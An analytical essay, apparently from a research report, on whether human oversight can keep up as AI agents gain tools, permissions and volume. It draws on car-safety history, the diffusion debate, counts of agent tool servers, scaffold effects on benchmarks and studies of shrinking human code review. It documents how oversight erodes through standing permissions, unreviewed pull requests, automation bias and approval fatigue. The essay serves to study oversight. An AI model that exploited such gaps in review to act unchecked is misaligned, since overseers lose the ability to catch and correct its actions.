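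The fastest gain came from equipment people already had. In 1981, only about 11% of Americans wore their seat belts, by the CDC's figures. States began requiring belt use in 1984, and the number of lives vehicle technology saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, according to Kahane. Better belts could not have produced that rise so quickly, because most cars on the road predated the laws.

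The federal census of fatal crashes began in 1975, three years after deaths peaked, so it can't have caused deaths to start falling. But without it, the agency could not have worked out which devices saved lives. Between 1975 and Kahane's study, the agency completed 82 evaluations of vehicle standards and related technologies.

Kahane also estimates that without safer vehicles and belt use, deaths among people in cars and light trucks would have risen from about 28,300 in 1960 to about 49,200 in 2012. The actual number in 2012 was about 21,700. Miles driven had quadrupled, and better roads, drivers and medicine would not have been enough to offset the increase. Slower growth in driving helped start the decline in deaths, but it took decades of engineering and law to sustain it.

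The comparison with AI has serious limits. The road figures compare wider use with safety rather than capability, and greater speed makes a car more capable but not safer. Every mile also had a driver watching the road, so supervision grew automatically with use, whereas a firm can start another hundred agents without adding anyone to watch them. The car's history is therefore useful evidence about total harm but provides very little evidence about hours of oversight work. Finally, total miles are a fair guide to total deaths because most fatal crashes kill one or a few people, but they would be a poor guide if one trip in a billion could destroy a city.

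### How much time would slow diffusion give overseers?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the history of general-purpose technologies to AI. It distinguishes four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption increases, and it may require firms, laws and customs to change. Each process has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods does not necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy.

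The processes also need different measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. METR's time horizons and the Census Bureau's adoption rate therefore measure different stages, and either can change quickly while the other barely moves.

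Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test under every condition in which they will be used. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already suspected the condition. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further.

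If this pattern holds, overseers have time to prepare where they need it most. A hospital could run a diagnostic model alongside its doctors for a year, find a problem like the antibiotics one, and train its reviewers before relying on the results. The total amount of oversight work would still grow, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rising share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Slow diffusion would spread that growth over decades, giving organisations a chance to train people for the work.

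Governments can have time to regulate a technology and still not use it, as happened with cars in the United States. Nearly 1.5 million people died on American roads between 1900 and the end of 1965, before Congress authorised national vehicle standards.

The evidence for caution also has a gap, because slow diffusion in safety-critical areas protects people only if somebody has recognised that the area is safety-critical. The 50 uses on the list are obviously consequential decisions about people, and organisations treat them that way. A general office agent may never go through a hospital's or court's approval process, even if someone later connects it to a payment system.

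### Does AI have to wait as long?

A factory owner who wanted to use electricity in 1900 had to wait for power lines, motors and eventually a new building. AI reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have, so estimates based on earlier infrastructure delays may overstate the time available.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and reply that adoption depends on use, and that making a product available to everyone doesn't change anyone's habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Generative AI reached that 40% within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for many more hours, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption could turn out to have been slower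 by some measures. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, is more enthusiastic but also finds that AI plays little part in most people's daily lives, and argues that society resists change more now than in earlier eras.

Their reply is persuasive about people who have yet to change how they work, but less so about firms that already have. Once a company has connected agents to its code and email, the slow part is done, and a supplier can change what those agents do through a software update. Anthropic did something close to this when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code, which could reduce the share of actions that people review without any new customer adopting anything. By contrast, a factory with shafts and belts could not have switched to unit drive overnight, however good the motors were.

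Another criticism, made in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (oliviahelens), is that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies. That inference does need a separate argument, because a technology could spread as gradually as electricity did and still have failures that nobody could contain with the methods that worked for electricity. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts a related limit, saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

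The delays in adopting earlier technologies are therefore a better guide for some overseers than for others. A hospital that has yet to approve its first diagnostic model probably has years to plan, because testing, regulation and retraining will take time. But a software company that already lets agents change its code may have only until the next model update to prepare.

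## How do tools and permissions extend what an unchanged model can do?

A supplier or customer can give an agent more to do without changing its model, by changing the scaffolding to add a tool or remove a request for approval. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted about 4,900 public tools for AI agents in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Such growth complicates comparisons between wider use and greater capability, because new scaffolding can look like either.

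### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write an email but can't send one. To let it act, a developer writes a program that puts descriptions of some tools into the model's input, along with the user's request. If the model's output names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs, such as an address and a message, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then requests another tool or gives a final answer. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one task.

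The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program must also provide memory by passing back a record of earlier steps. Once the record exceeds the input limit, the program might drop the oldest part or have the model summarise it. Permissions are the program's rules about which tool requests to run immediately, which to refuse and which to hold until a person approves them.

Suppose a property manager receives 100 repair requests a day and uses the same model throughout.

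| Setup | Agent's actions per day | Items staff check per day | Actions nobody checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: staff send the drafts themselves | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Email tool added | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Booking tool and repeated calls added: the agent books 40 tradespeople and confirms each visit | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Memory added: the agent chases 20 unfinished jobs | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Standing permission for routine emails and jobs under £200 | 200 | 30 | 170 |

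When the model only produces text, checking takes little extra work, because somebody has to read a draft to send it. The email tool adds no checks, but it makes the existing ones optional. The booking tool adds actions that cost money. Memory adds follow-ups and lets mistakes last. If the agent wrongly records that a tenant has agreed to let plumbers in when she is out, every later booking relies on that record. The standing permission then cuts checking by 85% and leaves errors unchanged. In the workload identity, tools and repeated calls raise a, and permission lowers r.

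Stein separates the same factors. An agent's tools define its action space, the set of things it can do in the world. Its autonomy depends on how it is configured. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations deploying agents typically let them take at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent's goal complexity, meaning how well it can break a long task into steps and complete them, depends on memory and on the model. Of the three, only goal complexity depends on the model, and even that can grow without a better one.

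### What developers are connecting agents to

Most public tools for agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to any agent that follows the protocol. Coinbase's server lets an agent send cryptocurrency, and Ticketmaster's lets an agent search for tickets.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched for these servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The search found 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, removed those that weren't valid servers, and further filtering left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The same model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the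 agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts who labelled samples without seeing the model's answers chose the same type 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts, which were available for about a fifth of the servers.

Stein describes the action space by each tool's direct impact (perception, reasoning or action), its generality, the kind of work it supports, where people use it, and whether an AI system helped write it.

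Direct impact changed most visibly, with action tools rising from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, mainly because developers took up tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. But downloads are recorded per server, and Stein counts each one as a use of every tool on the server. A browser server with many clicking and typing tools therefore adds many counted uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads a page. A few popular servers could account for much of the rise.

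Total volume grew far more than the share of action tools did, so it matters more for the number of actions. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a factor of 175. The rise in action tools' share from 27% to 65% would by itself have increased their use only 2.4-fold.

General-purpose tools, which work in open settings such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. General-purpose tools are harder to supervise than narrow ones. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious use, so a firm can block it or require approval every time. A browser can fetch a file the user needs or a piece of malware, so a reviewer has to check what the agent was doing, which increases the review time per action, t.

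Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, which fits the earlier evidence that a small group of heavy users produces most of the growth. This concentration in software also limits the danger somewhat, since programmers can usually undo a bad edit. Most action tools support what Stein classes as medium-stakes occupations, such as running computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, they tend to handle the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. About half of the downloads came from the United States, though the registry that supplied the locations has mostly Western users.

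The share of new servers that developers built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted only projects with labelled traces of AI help in their first month, such as a note naming a coding agent as co-author. The true share is therefore probably higher, though some of the rise may come from better labelling. Claude Code was the agent in 69% of the AI-assisted cases. Until recently, the time people needed to write each new tool limited how many were built. Stein worries that tools may now multiply faster than people can oversee them.

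These figures cover only public tools. They exclude private ones, such as a bank's link between an agent and its ledger, and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Download counts also don't measure how often agents use a tool. Setting up an agent on a new virtual machine can add a download even if the agent never uses the tool, while a copy installed once could run thousands of times a day. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. They are good evidence that far more actions are available to agents, but a poor measure of how many actions agents take.

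The data is still useful to a regulator who would otherwise hear about a new practice only after the first accident. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein used it to track servers that can execute payments. There were 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators see less. This increase of about 34-fold is close to the 36-fold growth in tools overall, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as other tools. The count does not show how much money agents moved. Stein proposes using it to decide whom to interview and whose usage data to request, which seems about right for evidence of this quality. The method would stop working if agents began to write their own tools as needed, because those tools would never appear in a public registry.

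### The same model in different setups

Scaffolding also affects how well a model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model achieved this score in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

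The two setups differ in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version's best scores were 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. Turning the model's reasoning effort down from the maximum to "low" cut its score to 17.5% with the standard setup, but it still scored 98.0% with the adapted one.

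OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh, while its oldest moves dropped out of the record. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number. ARC Prize replied, according to the news site The Decoder, that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The choice of setup can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, by Faisal's account, but its best listed score of 97.7% is below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

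Coding tests show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real faults in software, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that scores for the same model differed by a median of 15.6 percentage points between scaffolds, while scores for the same scaffold differed by a median of 12.0 points between models. These figures don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold also differed by a median of 5.4 points, and when both effects were fitted together, the range was somewhat wider for models (47.9 points) than for scaffolds (37.6 points).

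Evidence is mixed on whether the setup matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range combines two models, however, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 alone. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the performance of one of its models as robust across several scaffolds. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, still lost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3. Long games depend heavily on memory, and a better model may make up for clumsy tools more easily than for lost memory of earlier moves.

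A score can also stay much the same while the reviewer's job changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds around Claude Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research by running its code. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the text that the unmodified code printed and 3% from a chart. In the other scaffold, the figures were 21% and 31%. A reviewer of the second system would need to watch for misread charts, which hardly come up in the first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. A firm could therefore switch scaffolds and see the same error rate while its reviewers look for errors in the wrong places.

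### Does scaffolding count as breadth or capability?

If capability means a model's best performance, it seems to include performance with the best scaffold anyone has found. *ReCreate* (2026) supports this view. It compared five coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The strongest agent solved 147, but the five together solved 184, so the model could solve at least 37 of the problems that the strongest agent failed. On this view, better memory improved GPT-6.2 Astra's results by drawing on capability it already had, not by making it more capable.

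Connecting a model to a bank account lets its mistakes affect the money there, without making it better at any task it could already attempt. Extra tools can even make an agent worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Whether new scaffolding counts as wider use or as a smarter model can decide the answer to the main question. Suppose a firm's agents take six times as many consequential actions as a year ago. More teams using agents account for a factor of 1.5, new scaffolding for a factor of 2 and a better model for another factor of 2. Wider use then contributes more than smarter models if scaffolding counts as use (3 versus 2), but less if it counts as part of the model's improvement (1.5 versus 4).

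| Where scaffolding goes | Breadth | Capability | Larger cause of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With breadth | × 3 | × 2 | Breadth |
| With capability | × 1.5 | × 4 | Capability |

Nothing about the firm differs between the two rows, and its reviewers have the same amount to do.

It makes more sense to classify scaffolding by what it changes. It counts as capability if it makes an agent better at a task it could already attempt, without changing its access, and as breadth if it lets the agent affect something new or act without asking. The memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore capability, while the property manager's booking tool, the £200 permission and the 1,578 payment servers are breadth.

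Some additions both improve a model's performance and widen what it can change. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer. For one maze game it wrote a route planner, then a program for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols. In the sandbox these programs only improved its play, but the ability to run code would also let an agent on a company's network change the company's files. Models and scaffolds also develop together. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its maker's own framework than in a general one, though on only ten scenarios, and suggests that the model and the framework's tools have been tuned to each other. And when a better coding model makes MCP servers easy to write, the extra breadth comes from capability. We can therefore use the split to describe what changed at a given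 firm, but not to explain why.

The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. A firm that rents a model can't remove one of its skills, so it has to test the model, restrict it or rent another. But the firm can usually withdraw tools and permissions itself. If the property manager finds that the agent is booking the wrong plumbers, lowering the £200 limit sends those bookings back to staff for review the same afternoon, though staff lose the time that the permission had saved.

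## Can human reviewers keep up with the volume?

Withdrawing an agent's permission sends work back to people, which helps only if they have time to do it properly. The best evidence on whether they do comes from software development. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. The records show who reviewed each one. At one company whose output tripled, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

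### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

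Early adopters of AI were already more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have given AI credit for differences that existed beforehand. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after taking up AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2. The method attributes the ratio, 1.25, to AI. The main model is

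ln(y) = d + m + β × A + γ × ln(1 + L)

where y is a developer's pull requests in a month, d is that developer's usual level and m is whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% at the usage levels of April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise that users and non-users shared, and the data can't show how much of that rise AI caused.

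Anthropic released three new models during the study, so He and colleagues could test whether better models had added to the gain. AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of the three releases. This is weak evidence that growing use created the extra work, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models.

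The company's spending suggests that token use is a poor guide to reviewers' workload. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of the increase in spending probably came from developers switching from Cursor, a rival tool that the company dropped. But even if half of it did, token spending would have grown several times faster than the number of changes people had to check.

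Because more developers were also active, the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and they approved most of the others without comment. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded and may not start in the same months as the volume figures.

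| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | × 3.1 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | × 1.7 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 | × 2.9 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | × 9 |

The number of pull requests with human comments grew barely faster than the number of reviewers. He et al. found the same pattern in individual records, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. But the changes were getting longer, so it would be surprising if reviewers had found so many more of them faultless.

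Waiting times support the explanation that the company got faster overall by sending fewer changes through the slow queue for human review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that drew human comments took at least 63 hours to go from first commit (a saved step in the work) to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell.

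### Did quality suffer?

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Their share should have risen if reviewers had started letting through much more broken code. He and colleagues also looked for quick repairs, and found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

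This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a change breaks the payment page, developers usually revert it within hours. But they revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find undoing it easier than patching it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does a third copy of an existing function. Undoing a change also gets harder as other work builds on it, and at this company other work was arriving three times as fast.

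The rise in bug fixes gives some reason for concern. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been repairing AI's mistakes or fixing old bugs they had put off. The company's list of reported faults might have shown which, but He and colleagues had no access to it. Reverts per developer also rose about 1.4-fold, so the work of handling failures grew even though the failure rate, by this measure, did not.

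Automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, and a rough calculation shows how good they would have to be. Suppose one change in ten has a fault, and people find half the faults in the changes they comment on and none in the changes they approve without comment. Of 1,000 changes in early 2025, 100 would be faulty, and people would catch about 20 of those faults and miss 80. By April 2026, there would be 3,100 changes and 310 faults, and people would catch 33 and miss 277. To bring the number of missed faults back down to 80, automated reviewers, which read 84% of the changes, would need to catch about 85% of the faults people missed in those changes. The detection rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the small amount of automated review at the start, but it shows why 84% coverage is not enough by itself. Researchers have only begun to measure how many faults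 these tools find.

Developers at a larger company like the tools but still struggle with the volume. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Some 82% had used AI to help them review, 78% said it made their reviews better and 68% said it made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that people use the tools because their queues are long, which seems more likely than the tools causing the queues. In the burden equation, AI can shorten each review, but the number and length of the changes can grow enough to cancel the saving.

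Among survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI arrived, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. One interviewee said of code authors in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." The survey's response rate was 9%, and developers who were annoyed about reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Three of the survey's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so their interests would tend to favour a more positive result.

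Reviewers there used to read a careful colleague's code more lightly than a beginner's, but they have also lost that shortcut. If they can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote, or even read, the colleague's reputation is a poor guide, so they have to review each change from scratch. About half of those asked said authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, roughly twice as many as said this happened less often.

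### Public projects give a less consistent picture

A company under orders to double its output is an extreme case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code in the nine months to June 2026 as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

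People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed traces of AI than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. In April 2026, the rates were 70.4% and 78.5%. But those figures give every pull request equal weight, so the busiest projects dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues calculated a rate for each project and weighted it by the number of core contributors, the gap disappeared. For the same month, the weighted rates were 78.0% for pull requests with traces of AI and 77.5% for the others.

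Two hypothetical projects show how this can happen. The first reviews 60% of the changes it merges and the second reviews 90%, whether or not AI wrote them. The first merges 800 AI-written changes and 400 others, while the second merges 200 AI-written changes and 600 others. Together, people have reviewed 660 of the 1,000 AI-written changes (66%) and 780 of the 1,000 others (78%). The 12-point gap arises because the project that reviews less merges most of the AI-written code. If the projects have the same number of core contributors, weighting them by that number gives a review rate of 75% for both kinds of code.

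The weighted figure better shows whether contributors typically accept AI-written code without review, and it suggests that they don't. The unweighted figure matters more for the oversight burden, because a change has still gone unreviewed whether the reason is the AI or the project. The comparison also obscures any real difference between AI-written and other code, because the "other" changes include many that AI helped write. Bodkin and colleagues could identify AI use only from traces such as a note crediting the tool.

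By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits as the remedy, read this as a sign of declining attention. But the decline could also occur because AI tools can write long-winded code and remove the small errors that used to attract comments. And if code per contributor grew 2.8-fold while comments per line fell to 46%, each contributor's code would still receive about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This is only a rough check because it combines two different samples, but it fits the company's experience. Reviewers seem to be doing about as much as before or slightly more, spread over far more code.

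The share of unreviewed code can also fall as agents become common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in one set of public projects in mid-2025 had not been reviewed by a person. By early 2026, about 14% went unreviewed, the same share as for human-written ones. Developers may have tried merging agents' work unchecked and then decided against it, or the agents may have spread to projects with stricter review habits. The result conflicts with work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

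Agarwal and colleagues warn that reasonable choices about what to count can reverse such findings. The developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of code review, which is to have someone other than the person who wanted the change look at it. But the developer may have read the agent's code more closely than a busy colleague would have, so treating that code as unreviewed would be too harsh.

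### How people supervise an agent while it works

People can also check an agent while it is working. When Anthropic studied agent autonomy, Claude Code users approved each action in advance by default, but they could instead let the agent run and interrupt it. As users gained experience, they roughly doubled their use of automatic approval and interrupted nearly twice as often.

The most experienced users in these figures are unusual. Anthropic counted only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have left before they could count as experienced. The pattern therefore shows how enthusiasts behave, and other users may behave differently. However, enthusiasts do account for a lot of the work, and a later Anthropic study found that average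 use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

Interruptions also measure supervision only loosely. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly oversight. But another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask the user a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions save people from spotting every problem themselves, provided the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments.

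Anthropic sampled tool calls from customers' own agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step is least practical on long tasks, where a mistake can also affect the most later steps.

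The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. So at least 27% of calls had no person involved. The 73% also can't be used as the share reviewed in the burden equation, because a person can be involved in a conversation without checking what the agent does next. If people were absent from the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible as often as from the rest, about 0.2% of all actions were both irreversible and unattended. That would be about 130 of the invented company's 60,000 actions a day.

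Anthropic argues that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. As evidence, it cites that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, and that its own staff intervened less while the agent succeeded more often on their hardest tasks.

The smooth growth is weaker evidence than it looks. He and his colleagues point out that developers at their company took up each new model over several months, which would turn a sudden improvement into a steady climb. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled. Among staff, success rose and interventions fell, but a better model would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show whether the change came from a new model's improvement or an old model's unused ability.

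That definition also depends on how often a model must succeed at a task before we say it "could handle" it. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is the task length at which the model fails half the time. An accountant who let an agent prepare tax returns of that difficulty unattended would have to redo half of them. So for many jobs, part of the overhang is due to sensible caution.

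Anthropic's data come from one supplier and mostly concern software, where people can run the code to see if it works. Checking a legal argument can take nearly as much expertise as writing it, so a reviewer can't supervise that work by waiting for something to look wrong. In the study of customers' agents, researchers also couldn't link separate tool calls into complete tasks or see what happened in customers' own systems, where a person may have checked the result later. Some of the most alarming tool calls were probably security tests.

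### Why checking gets worse with practice

People who supervise reliable machines tend to get worse at supervising them. Psychologists and engineers studied this decades ago in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, applies their findings to AI agents.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It gets worse when people are overloaded, because they fall back on rules of thumb. For example, developers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reviewers are also subject to anchoring, which means they are more likely to agree with the machine's answer if they see it before forming their own opinion. Code review is prone to this because the reviewer always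 sees the proposed answer first.

Approval fatigue comes from repetition. If an agent asks permission for every file it opens, its user learns to click "yes", because nearly every request is harmless and refusing one delays the user's own work. A harmful request looks much like the harmless ones before it, so more requests for approval can weaken oversight. The burden equation doesn't account for this possibility because it treats every review as equally good. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of those who had reviewed code before AI arrived said they now found review more draining, and 24% disagreed.

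Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar effect in randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code. Bodkin and colleagues report that the developers who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average.

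Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey, because the two groups should have been alike at the start. But it concerns people learning a skill, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget how to read code. It points to a possible shortage of reviewers later, when today's beginners should be taking over the difficult checks. Newman and colleagues found a similar threat to on-the-job training, as 62% of respondents said review felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed.

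Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that a manager who wants careful reviews should make someone answerable for them and allow enough time to do them. The company in He and colleagues' study measured its progress by the number of merged pull requests, which doesn't reflect how carefully people reviewed them.

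### Are people supervising less, or differently?

Anthropic favours the second reading, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without making anyone safer. Newman and colleagues' results partly support this, since 71% of respondents said their reviews now focused more on design and purpose, leaving small errors to software. If that is the only change, fewer comments could mean that reviewers are using their time better.

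But 47% of respondents also said they now failed more often to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. People who had deliberately switched to a better method would be unlikely to describe it that way. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world."

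Surveys of executives don't help much. In Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, half of the security leaders said AI already acted at their organisations without direct human review. Snyk sells security software, so it benefits from alarm, and it acknowledges in the report that some of this autonomy is only perceived. Cequence Security, which has the same interest, worked with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates to survey 202 IT and security leaders. According to SecurityBrief UK, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% enforced such a limit. If executives can be that wrong about their agents' permissions, they may be just as wrong about how closely their staff supervise those agents.

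Both changes are probably happening, in different places. An individual Claude Code user who interrupts more often has at least replaced one kind of checking with another. The decline in review at the company He and colleagues studied is harder to explain that way. By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review, and nobody has shown that people were checking them by other means. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

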